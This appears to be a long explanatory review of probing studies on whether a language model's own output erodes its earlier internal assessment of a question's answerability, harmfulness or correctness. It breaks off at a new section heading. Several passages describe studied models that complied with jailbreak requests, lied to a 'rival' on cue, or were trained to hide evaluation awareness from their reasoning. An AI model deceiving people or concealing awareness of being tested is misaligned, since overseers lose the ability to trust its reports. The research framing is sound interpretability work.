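# Does a Language Model's Own Output Overwrite Its Earlier Internal Assessment?

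## How a model reads its own words, and what "overwrite" could mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on all the text so far. Researchers have found that they can read a good deal about a response from the network's internal states before it writes the first word, including whether the question has an answer, whether the request is harmful, and whether the answer is likely to be wrong. Information that can be read this way is called an internal assessment, even if the model never puts it into words. The term implies nothing about whether the model has beliefs.

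Some experiments suggest that the assessment fades once the model starts writing. In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw it weaken after the first token in models that answer questions about images, and proposed that such a model "fools itself" as it writes. On this account, the model writes a confident opening, reads it back, and the opening displaces the doubt. Whether it displaces anything depends on how the network stores what it has computed, which follows fairly strict rules.

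### One token at a time

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the response. To choose token $k$, the network $M$ takes in the prompt together with the response so far and puts out one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

$$\ell_k = M(x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

LLaVA, one of the models that Zhao and colleagues studied, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so $\ell_k$ is a list of 32,000 numbers. A function called softmax turns the list into probabilities, and a decoding rule picks a token. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software appends that token to the input and repeats the process until the chosen token is an end marker or the response reaches a length limit.

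The output prefix is the tokens already written in the reply. They enter the network the same way the prompt does, and the network has no separate channel to distinguish tokens it picked from tokens someone else typed into its turn (a practice known as prefilling). A single token can matter a lot. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, took 30 questions that a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, had answered wrongly and forced each reply to open with "As". Eleven replies became refusals, because this model tends to begin remarks about its knowledge cutoff with "As".

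### Layers, attention and the cache

Between the input and the logits lies a stack of layers. At every token position every layer produces a vector, the hidden state; Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared stream. Each layer takes the vector that comes up from below and adds two things to it:

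$$h_\ell^t = h_{\ell-1}^t + a_\ell^t + m_\ell^t,$$

where $t$ is the position and $\ell$ the layer. The term $m$ comes from a small network that works on one position by itself. The term $a$ comes from attention, the only component that moves information between positions.

In attention, each position computes a query, a key and a value from its hidden state. Keys and values are linear projections, $k = W_K h$ and $v = W_V h$ in the notation of *InfoFlow KV* (2026), with matrices fixed by training. The model compares a position's query with the keys and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. The attention output at that position is the weighted sum of the values. In a model that generates text, a causal mask sets the weight on every later position to zero, so position 3 can draw only on positions 1, 2 and 3.

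The mask lets the software avoid a lot of repeated computation. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) points out that keys and values for earlier tokens already exist from previous steps, so the software keeps them in the KV cache and uses only the newest token's query in the current step. A single pass over the whole prompt, called the prefill stage, fills the cache. *DropKV* (2026) distinguishes this from the decoding stage, in which the model adds each new token's key and value to the cache.

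A four-token example with invented numbers shows what this means for overwriting. The prompt is "Atlantis mayor ?", which has three tokens and no true answer, and the model begins its reply with "Mr". For simplicity, suppose one attention head carries a single number at each position, representing evidence that the question is unanswerable. The number is 2 at "Atlantis", 1 at "mayor", 0 at "?" and −3 at "Mr", because "Mr" usually starts a real answer.

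| Position | Weight on "Atlantis" | on "mayor" | on "?" | on "Mr" | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 "Atlantis" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 "mayor" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 3 "?" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 4 "Mr" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

Before the model wrote "Mr", the table had only its first three rows, and their numbers were the same as they are now. The new token adds a row at the bottom and a column that is zero in every earlier row. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) uses this to explain why caching works. Layer 1 at positions 1 to 3 depends only on tokens 1 to 3, so the new token doesn't change it. Layer 2 at those positions depends only on layer 1 at those positions, so it doesn't change either, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

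The evidence is still available after position 4, although anyone who measures only the −0.9 there may conclude that it has gone. The 1.3 is still at position 3, the 2 and the 1 are still in the cache, and a different head at position 5 could get the 2 back by putting all its weight on "Atlantis". Position 5 can recover it only through attention. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a direct test of this. The experimenters injected a perturbation into one span of text and blocked all attention out of that span after layer 6, and the perturbation disappeared completely from later readouts.

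So in an ordinary transformer, a later token cannot literally overwrite an earlier state. However, some software removes cache entries to save memory, and *DropKV* is a method for choosing which ones. Recurrent networks, an older design, can overwrite earlier states because they carry one fixed-size state forward and rewrite it at every word.

The example also shows why "the first token" is ambiguous. The state at "?", the last prompt token, produces the logits for "Mr", but "Mr" has its own hidden state only after the software feeds it back in. Kazei reads the state at the last prompt token because it can draw on the whole prompt, a single linear step turns its top-layer version into the first token's logits, and no generated text has affected it yet. Zhao and colleagues mostly read the first token's logits, which come from that same position, but in a separate test they read hidden states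 one position later, after the first token had been fed back in.

### Reading a state with a probe

The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that maps a hidden state (or a list of logits) to a score, $s = w \cdot h + b$. A researcher runs the model on prompts with known labels and saves the states at one position and layer. The researcher then adjusts $w$ and $b$ until positive cases tend to score high and negative ones low, and tests the probe on prompts that were not used to fit it.

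The most common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three unanswerable questions score 9, 7 and 4, and three answerable ones score 6, 3 and 1. Of the nine ways to pair an unanswerable question with an answerable one, the unanswerable question scores higher in eight (the exception is 4 against 6). AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

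AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no". With a cut-off at 5, the probe classifies four of the six questions correctly. If we subtract 5 from every score but keep the same cut-off, the probe classifies all six as answerable and is right about only three, yet AUROC is still 0.89. If we instead reverse the sign of every original score, AUROC drops to 1/9, or about 0.11. The scores still carry as much information as before, because reversing the signs again restores 0.89.

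A probe's high accuracy may reflect features of the question more than anything about the model. Kazei compared each probe with classifiers that saw only question features, such as wording, topic and expected difficulty. The hidden-state probe predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly with 82.4% accuracy, and the best of these classifiers reached 80.0%, a difference within the noise. The gap was wider for distinguishing upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, at 89.4% against 82.0%, so the hidden state clearly added information on that task.

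Then there is the matter of use. The probe is a separate classifier that the researcher bolts on, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the disconnect between it and the original model a main limitation of the method. A hidden state can hold what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, which earlier processing produced and nothing downstream reads. To find out, one has to intervene. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did so in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). In the simplest case their method deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction,

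$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. They found that high probe performance does not mean the model uses the information.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses in a toy setting where the right mechanism is known. Their two-layer transformers learned to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read nesting depth from the hidden states (its estimates correlated with the true depth at about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task), but deleting that signal did not reduce accuracy. Cutting the attention link from the closing bracket to the opener it had to match reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. However, a further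 test on queries and keys indicated that the depth and distance signals do help to steer attention. Barez and colleagues also warn that an ablation without effect never proves that information is unused, because a redundant copy may do the same job elsewhere.

### What the label describes

A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on, and experiments on fading assessments use two kinds. Prompt labels describe the input, such as whether a question is unanswerable or a request is harmful. Response labels describe the output, such as whether an answer is correct or a text is harmful. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions and the model declines, the exchange is harmful by the prompt label and safe by the response label. Whether a monitor is right to flag that exchange depends on which label its builders meant it to predict.

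The distinction also affects how a probe's score should change over a response. A prompt label is true at every token, so a falling score suggests that later states carry less information about it. The score can also rise late, because once the model has written "I can't help with that", the probe can detect the refusal itself. With a response label, a probe at the last prompt token has to predict something about text that does not exist yet. If the decoding rule samples at random, the same prompt may lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, which limits the score of any probe that uses only the prompt. The score should rise by the end of the response, when the text is complete.

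Zhao and colleagues used both kinds of label. Their prompt labels marked unanswerable questions, deceptive questions and jailbreaking attempts (prompts built to get round a model's safety training), and their response label marked whether a maths answer was correct. The prompt labels could be partly predicted without LLaVA, the model being probed. CLIP, a smaller model that matches images with captions, separated jailbreaking attempts from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.958 using the text alone, while a probe on LLaVA's first-token logits scored 0.970. Part of what fades after the first token may therefore be the model's record of how the prompt was worded.

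### Refitted and transferred probes

To follow a signal along a response, researchers can train a new probe at each position, as Zhao and colleagues did, or train one probe at a single position and apply it unchanged at the others. The first method tests whether any linear readout works at each position. The second is stricter because it requires the original readout to keep working, so the probe can fail even when the information is fully intact.

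In the mildest case, the probe's cut-off is in the wrong place. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a small transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. They fitted probes at the end of the clues to detect whether a given digit already appears in a given row, column or box. On later steps, the frozen probes' accuracy fell towards zero, but their AUROC in the middle layers stayed at 1.0. As the grid fills up, almost every digit is present in almost every row, column and box, so a cut-off tuned to a sparse grid no longer fits. The model was also using these directions, since its top choice changed 99% of the time when Kniazev and Fijalkow altered them to make a digit look already placed.

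The scores along a direction can also reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B, using the model's internal state at the "Yes" or "No" that answers a question. They then told the model that today was opposite day. After a few exchanges, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. To make the direction more robust, they refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training set, but it still inverted during a conversation about the model's consciousness. This happened only for questions on that topic, and true answers about basic science still scored as more factual than false ones. The results were similar whether the model had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had replayed a script from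 elsewhere.

According to *Represented but misread* (2026), training a finished model further partly changes its internal state at the last prompt position. Probes trained on the version from before or after this training and tested on the other lost some, but not all, of their accuracy there. Probes trained and tested on the same version still worked, though in four of six model families they worked less well after the further training on at least one set of texts. The paper describes this readout position as "reorganized rather than replaced".

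Refitting a probe doesn't settle everything, because the new probe is only as good as its training set. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which a model sees a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. On rival trials, with a version of Gemma that had learned to lie every time, that probe scored an AUROC of 0.006, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The second probe had about twice as many examples and had seen labelled rival trials, so the comparison isn't a clean test of why the first one failed, but it does show that the hidden states still contained the bit. In a second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, refitting gave worse results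 for one wording of the instructions. The refitted probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and a frozen one scored 0.986, though both were perfect on ally trials.

### Four readings of "overwrite"

"Overwrite" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

The most modest claim is that the signal is harder to read at later positions. A fall in AUROC across positions would support this claim if the probe were refitted at each position and the prompt label, amount of training data and set of responses stayed the same. The set of responses matters because only long responses reach position 50, and those may be the harder cases. A decline in a transferred probe's AUROC is not enough, for the reasons above. In the Atlantis example, the claim is true at position 4 even though every earlier state is intact.

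The claim that the signal is gone from all stored states is much stronger. With a full cache, the causal mask nearly rules this out. If a probe could read the assessment at the last prompt token before generation, it can still read it there a thousand tokens later, apart from rounding differences. The argument has a small gap because the cache holds keys and values, not hidden states, and the projections may drop something the probe relied on. Supporting the claim would require probes to perform at chance on every retained position and layer, including probes trained on the cached keys and values. That result is most likely in a system that evicts or cuts off old context. Even then, a low score could mean that the probe was too simple.

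A signal might instead be present but no longer steer the output. Testing this takes an intervention as well as a probe, at several points in the response. Suppose the probe's AUROC is 0.9 at both token 1 and token 50, but deleting the signal, or blocking attention to the prompt positions that hold it, changes what the model writes at token 1 and not at token 50. That would support this explanation, although the model could still be using a redundant copy of the signal that the intervention missed. Adding a signal is a useful complement to deleting it, but Lampinen and colleagues found that the same push could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state towards refusal, which made nearly all of 30 wrong answers open like refusals. 30% of them ended as refusals, about the same as the 37% that came from forcing the word "As" with no push.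 Thirty questions are too few to show that the rates are equal, but the push seems to produce refusals by changing the first word, which then shapes the rest of the response.

Finally, the model may have revised its assessment for good reason. The assessment at the last prompt token is a first guess, and a model that works through a problem in writing has more information by token 200. When early and late scores disagree, we can check which one matches the outcome. This check makes most sense for labels that describe the response. A request for bomb-making instructions is still harmful halfway through the answer, so for a label that describes the prompt, the late score can be an improvement only where the early one was wrong. Context can also change which answer is wanted. In an opposite-day conversation, Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as the user had asked. It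 is harder to see a good reason for the drop on questions about chakras, where accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero after a replayed conversation in which the assistant ends up describing itself as a god.

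## Probe accuracy along a response: a decline, and a decline that reverses

The idea that a model's own words displace its first judgment comes from an experiment on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question as input. Zhao and colleagues tested seven of them (LLaVA in two sizes, InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl, LLaMA-Adapter, MMGPT and MiniGPT-4), all of which readily give bad answers to certain kinds of question. They wanted to know whether the models nevertheless contain some internal sign, before they answer, that something is wrong with the question.

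### The original experiment

The unanswerable questions came from VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and asked spoken questions about. Some of the photographs don't show enough to answer the question. The harmful requests came from MM-SafetyBench, which pairs malicious text with images designed to get past a model's safety training. The deceptive questions had a false premise, such as asking what the three cats are doing when the picture shows two. The benchmarks for harmful and deceptive questions contained no ordinary questions, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write ordinary questions, 1,800 for the safety task and 1,000 for the deception task.

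The researchers recorded the logits from which the model picks each token of its reply, and trained a logistic regression probe on them to separate problematic questions from ordinary ones. For the smaller LLaVA, with the questions in their original wording, the probe on the first-token logits reached an AUROC of 0.90 on unanswerable questions, 0.97 on harmful requests and 0.97 on deceptive questions. Results for the other models were close to these. On VizWiz, the dataset with the unanswerable questions, the probes for all seven models scored between 0.86 and 0.91, whether the prompt contained only the question, added a hint that it might be unanswerable, or asked directly whether the question could be answered.

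The probe did much better than the models' own replies. LLaVA went along with 71% of the harmful requests and 80% of the deceptive questions, while the probe missed about 7% of each. When the researchers asked LLaVA whether a VizWiz question was answerable, its preference between the two replies gave an AUROC of 0.75, and a probe on the same logits gave 0.90. First-token logits also predicted whether an answer to a maths problem would be right, and did so better than the model's own judgement of its answer.

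They then trained a new probe on the logits for the second token, another for the third, and so on, and the scores gradually fell. They had expected this because they hypothesized that a model becomes more confident in its output as it conditions on what it has already written. They conclude that the results "may indicate" that the model has the most information at the start, but "fools itself and loses the information gradually".

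Accuracy recovered at the end of the reply. The logits from which the model picks the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the response, did about as well as the first-token logits. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model has to combine the question and the answer at that point to decide whether the reply is complete. If so, the information must have remained somewhere the last position could reach. However, the finished reply is also new evidence. A reply that ends by explaining why the photograph is too blurry indicates that the question can't be answered, and a refitted probe can use that as easily as an old assessment.

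They also tried correcting the opening of the response. When the probe flagged a request as harmful, the software replaced the first token with "Sorry, answering your question will generate harmful content, because" and let the model continue. In one example, InstructBLIP called the request illegal and unethical, then offered tips about encryption and avoiding suspicious activity. The opening words evidently influence the rest of the response, but they did not determine it in this example.

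### Why the logits might fade

A model uses its logits to choose the next word. At the start of a reply, "Sorry", "Yes" and "The" are all plausible, and the choice depends largely on whether the question is a good one. Later on, after "The cats are", the likely next words are "sitting" and "sleeping" whether there are two cats or three. The later logits could therefore carry less of the assessment even while the layers below them still hold all of it.

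A separate test by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation, at least for the first step of the reply. They trained a probe on each layer of LLaVA's hidden states at the first generated token, after the software had fed that token back into the model. After about ten layers, the probes performed about as well as the one trained on the first-token logits. Some middle layers did better, and the last several did slightly worse. So one token into the reply, a probe could still easily read the information from the middle layers. Zhao and colleagues didn't probe those layers at later tokens, which would have been the natural way to check the claim that the model loses the information.

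Probe accuracy may also decline for a reason specific to vision-language models. *CRoPS* (2026) compares a model's next-token probabilities with and without the picture, and finds that the difference shrinks drastically as the response gets longer. Some of this is expected, because the words already written describe the picture and the model can work from them. But two of the three tasks in the original experiment depend heavily on the picture by design, so a model that relies on it less as the response goes on could show a decline that a text-only model would not.

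### How much of the signal is in the dataset

The most damaging evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues' own control. They trained the same kind of classifier on CLIP, the smaller image-and-caption model, and it performed nearly as well as the one trained on LLaVA.

| What the classifier sees | Unanswerable | Harmful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, picture only | 0.800 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| CLIP, text only | 0.716 | 0.958 | 0.921 |
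| CLIP, both | 0.862 | 0.953 | 0.912 |
| LLaVA, first-token logits | 0.901 | 0.970 | 0.972 |

Spotting the false premise in a deceptive question by definition requires both the picture and the question, yet the text alone gives 0.921 and the picture alone gives no signal. GPT-4 wrote the deceptive and normal questions from different instructions, and the two sets evidently differ in wording. When the researchers checked the harmful requests by hand, they found stock phrases such as "without leaving a trace" and "discreetly", and pictures that were darker and gloomier than the normal ones.

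They conclude that most of the hidden knowledge in the logits comes from CLIP. That is plausible for the pictures, since LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder. It can't be right for the text, because the text-only scores come from CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't use. A simpler explanation for the high text-only scores is that the good and bad questions are easy to tell apart by their wording.

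First-token logits can carry incidental detail of this kind. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, and asked each for a one-word answer to whether an object was present. Linear probes on the highest logits for that word could recover the object's size and material, which were not part of the question, and to some degree details of other objects. Probes on only the "Yes" and "No" logits recovered mostly information that affects the answer, such as how much noise or blur the researchers had added to the picture. Blur can also make a VizWiz question unanswerable, so a probe could do quite well on that task by detecting bad photographs, even if the model had not assessed the question.

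The falling curve may therefore partly show how long the logits carry traces of wording and picture quality. Zhao and colleagues propose a better dataset that pairs two similar questions about the same picture, one answerable and one not. A decline on such data would be much stronger evidence that an assessment is fading.

### Text-only models give mixed results

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in seven text-only models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked the models 500 trivia questions and tested how well a probe could predict a wrong answer from the model's state at the last prompt token (position 0) and at each of the next four positions. Between positions 0 and 4, AUROC fell from 0.663 to 0.580 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.630 to 0.601 in Qwen2.5-7B, the newest of the seven. It fell similarly in GPT-2 XL, but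 was flat in Pythia-6.9B (0.603 and 0.604) and rose slightly in the three smallest models.

These are small effects on weak probes. Roy and colleagues count the first two declines as statistically significant, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.038, and write that only the Pythia-1.4B result would survive a Holm–Bonferroni correction for seven tests. But neither would, because that correction requires the smallest of the seven p-values to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The probes also differ in what they predict. Whether an answer is wrong is a response label, and trivia answers are often only a few tokens long, so by position 4 some of the models will already have written the answer.

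Probe accuracy seems to depend more on where a token sits relative to the answer than on how many tokens come before it. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) probed Mistral-7B-Instruct for errors at every layer and every token, from the last token of the question to the end of the reply. The signal was strong immediately after the prompt, strongest at the exact answer tokens (the few words that contain the answer), and rose again towards the end without returning to that level. If the reply is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a probe at "capital" has little information beyond the question, while a probe at "Sydney" can detect any information in the model's internal state about that particular answer. Averaging such replies by token number would blur the peak, because the answer comes early in some and late in others.

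### A curve shaped like a U

Another well-known curve falls and then recovers. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, wanted to know how much of a reply a model has settled before it starts. They trained small neural networks, with one hidden layer, on the hidden states of the prompt to predict six things about the reply:

- how long it would be
- how many reasoning steps it would take
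- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice option the model would pick after explaining itself
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The probes predicted all six better than chance in eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also worked on datasets they were not trained on, but less accurately.

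Dong and colleagues then measured probe accuracy along the reply for two of the tasks, the choice of animal and the correctness of answers to medical exam questions. They divided each reply into equal segments, stopping just before the animal's name in the first task, and applied their existing probes. Accuracy was high at the start, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as three phases of planning, in which the model first represents the reply as a whole, then mainly the next few words, and finally the outcome more clearly as the text builds up.

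The late rise is easy enough to explain in the animal task. The prompt asks for a single sentence, and one example reads "As Dependable was cruising down the highway, a chatty parrot". Once the model has written "a chatty", a parrot is a good guess from the text alone.

The dip is harder to interpret because the probes were transferred. It could reflect a loss of information or a mismatch between the probe and the states in the middle of a reply. The paper's appendix makes a mismatch seem more plausible than the main text does. It describes extra training examples, which Dong and colleagues made by cutting replies off at random "several tokens before key information appears", such as the animal's name or the chosen option. If most of the cuts fell shortly before that information, the training data covered the beginning of the reply and the approach to the answer, where accuracy is high, but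 little of the middle, where it is low. A mismatch alone would then be enough to produce the U-shaped curve. If the cuts fell evenly along the reply, the probes were trained on plenty of states from the middle, and a real loss of information becomes more likely. The appendix's description is consistent with both possibilities.

### What happens when the probe is new at each point

The direct test would be to train a new probe for each segment of the same replies. The closest substitute is *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025), which did this for maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B worked through problems from AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Olympiad (competition problems) and Cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises). The researchers trained a small neural network to predict whether the final answer would be correct, first from the prompt alone and then after each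 further tenth of the solution. Half the answers in each test set were correct, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Accuracy (%) after this share of the solution | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
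| Mistral, Olympiad | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

Probe accuracy does not dip in the middle of the response. At the halfway mark, every row is within two or three points of where it started, and with about 1,000 test problems per row, differences of that size are within the noise. This makes it less likely that the U-shaped curve reflects a general loss of information, though the models here were solving a different task from those in that curve.

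The exception is the 10% column for AQuA, where probe accuracy drops by about nine or ten points for both models, then recovers with a new probe by the 20% mark. The drop is too large to be noise, and Llama's doesn't come from the text. Afzal and colleagues trained BERT, an older text classifier, on the same prompts and partial solutions, and for Llama its accuracy barely moved (53.5% at the start, 54.2% at 10%). Probe accuracy may drop because solutions open with stock phrases, and the model's internal states there have more to do with the phrase than with the problem.

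Part of the probe's recovery late in the response comes from information visible in the text. On Mistral's AQuA solutions, the probe's accuracy climbs to 80.2%, but BERT's also climbs, from 60.1% to 71.8%. When Mistral got a problem wrong, it often wrote that the question or the options must contain a mistake, a sign of trouble that any reader can notice.

### Easy questions finish early

Probe accuracy can show a false decline even with a new probe at every position, if the set of responses changes between positions. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) gives the clearest case. David had Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, attempt 1,500 maths problems, half easy and half hard. He trained linear probes on the hidden states after 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 512 tokens to predict whether the answer would be correct.

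The probe's AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens, stayed around 0.8 past the hundredth token, and then declined. But by token 512 only 566 of the 1,500 solutions were still running, mostly on hard problems. When David looked at easy and hard problems separately, the decline largely disappeared. Between tokens 4 and 32, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on easy problems and from 0.72 to 0.76 on hard ones.

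The arithmetic shows why the mixture matters. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A probe that knew nothing except which half a problem came from would already score about 0.77:

$$0.726 \times 0.820 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.726 \times 0.180 + 0.274 \times 0.820) \approx 0.77.$$

Here 0.726 is the share of correct answers that belong to easy problems, and 0.180 is the share of wrong answers that do. The first term counts pairs in which the correct answer is to an easy problem and the wrong one is to a hard problem, and the bracket counts ties. Once the responses to easy problems have ended, the probe can no longer benefit from telling easy problems from hard ones. It has to tell hard problems apart from one another, so its score falls even if the hidden states have lost no information.

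More than a third of the solutions reached the 512-token limit, and a solution that stops there without an answer can hardly count as correct, so the probe may partly be predicting which solutions will run long. The later probes also had far fewer training examples. These problems make the 0.84 a less convincing measure of self-assessment, but they don't support the idea that the signal fades.

The same effect could have influenced the original vision-language experiment, since Zhao and colleagues don't say that they held the set of replies constant. Every completed reply has an end-of-sequence token, so a probe at that token covers the full set again, including the short replies. This could account for some of the recovery in accuracy at that token.

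### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 test more recent models and other kinds of assessment. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) gave nine open models, including Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-20B, descriptions of research ideas and probed for human experts' ratings of each idea's novelty on a five-point scale. These ratings are prompt labels, since they don't depend on what the model writes. The researchers probed the last layer at five points while the model was thinking and five more while it wrote its final response.

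Averaged over the nine models, the probes' score (macro-F1, which weights the five ratings equally) was 20.0 at the first thinking token, 18.9 halfway through the thinking and 22.3 at the end of it. It then fell to 19.0 at the first token of the response and 18.2 at the last. Schopf and colleagues argue that the model's assessment of the idea forms during the thinking and that wording a response then dilutes it. The averages fit that account, with no recovery at the end of the response. But guessing at random among five ratings scores up to 20 on this measure, so most of these probes detected very little. The pattern also varied between models. Gemma-3-12B scored highest halfway through its response, and the end of the thinking was the best of the ten points in only five of the nine models.

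Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its final response whenever it recognised that it was being tested, and to keep any mention of this out of its reasoning. They used the sign to label each response. They then applied probes fitted on the original model to the trained one at 11 points before the sign appeared, from the prompt to the output. None of the probes recovered the label reliably, and they also had to transfer from one version of the model to another. For both reasons, differences between the 11 points are weak evidence about whether an assessment fades.

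So the decline has not been cleanly replicated on a recent model. The largest model in any of these curves is Llama-3.1-70B, and the strongest current systems are absent because outside researchers can't read their internal states.

### Information spread over many tokens

All the curves so far treat each position on its own. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, ask what happens if one averages the hidden states over a whole response:

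$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t.$$

Qwen3-14B was given 1,024 image captions, without the images, and asked to imagine each scene. It wrote 128 tokens per caption. Kernel alignment measures how well the language model's similarities between captions, $K_{ij} = u_i^\top u_j$, agree with a separate vision model's similarities between the corresponding images, $L_{ij} = v_i^\top v_j$. Here $u_i$ is the language model's resulting vector for caption $i$, and $v_i$ is the vision model's vector for the matching image. For example, alignment goes up if both models place two harbour scenes close together.

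The average over the generated tokens had an alignment of 0.410, higher than that of any single token. The average over the prompt tokens was only 0.184, even though the prompt contained the entire caption. Single-token scores followed a regular pattern, staying low while the model wrote a generic preamble and rising as it began to recall relevant information and describe the scene. Inserting the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a response produced a spike before the model had written anything about the scene.

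This looks like the reverse of the original decline, and Zhao and colleagues mention earlier text-only work in which averaging over several tokens did not improve a probe. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a signal of size 1 is present at only one of ten tokens, and every token has independent noise of size 1. The average has a signal of 0.1 and noise of about 0.32, so its signal-to-noise ratio is about a third of that at the one good token. If the signal is present at all ten tokens, the average has a signal of 1 and the same reduced noise, so the ratio is about three times that of a single token. Real hidden states aren't independent, but the same principle applies. Averaging helps with the content of a scene because different tokens carry different parts of it, but it may well hurt with a yes-or-no assessment that is concentrated at the start, which would be a problem for safety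 monitors that pool their readings.

Wang and colleagues measured neither answerability nor harm, so their result can't show that an assessment survives. But one of their side experiments comes close to testing whether words displace knowledge. They had Qwen3-14B read responses by a weaker model, OLMo3-7B, including one that placed Dublin's Poolbeg Generating Station in Ontario. As Qwen's vectors were averaged over more of OLMo's text, their alignment first improved and then got worse. The researchers suspect it got worse because the later text contradicted what Qwen had stored. When each model read its own text, alignment kept improving, even though OLMo's text contained errors.

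### Which kinds of overwriting the curves can support

The curves support the claim that an assessment is sometimes harder to read at later positions. Two examples are the fall in LLaVA's logits and the brief drop at the 10% mark on AQuA. In both cases the researchers trained a new probe at each point, so a mismatched probe doesn't explain the decline. The curves don't support a steady decline as a general rule, because most of the maths curves are flat or rising, and controlling for difficulty removes most of the decline in Qwen3-8B.

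A curve of this kind cannot show that the assessment has gone from every stored state, because each probe reads only one position, and a transformer keeps the state at the last prompt token. A recurrent model would be a better test, because it can overwrite its earlier states. Zhao and colleagues included one, Cobra, and its first-token probe worked well (0.87, 0.94 and 0.93 on the three tasks), but they report no results for later tokens.

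For response labels, a rise in probe accuracy can mean that the model has improved on its first guess. The AQuA results fit this, though some of the improvement is visible in the text. A fall in accuracy for a prompt label is harder to interpret as the model revising its guess, because the right label doesn't change as the model writes.

Probe curves can't show whether the model uses the signal; that requires interventions. LLaVA's first-token logits separated harmful requests from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.97, yet it complied with 71% of the harmful ones. At that point, it had not yet written anything that could have displaced its assessment. Much of the failure to act on the signal may therefore come before the decline, and would remain even if the signal never faded.

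## False claims made to support an earlier wrong answer

Some of the evidence that a model's own words mislead it comes from its answers alone, without a probe of its internal states. A model sometimes answers a question wrongly, supports the answer with a false claim, and then rejects the same claim when asked about it in a separate conversation. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) named this hallucination snowballing and measured it in ChatGPT (which then ran GPT-3.5) and GPT-4.

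### Primes, senators and flights

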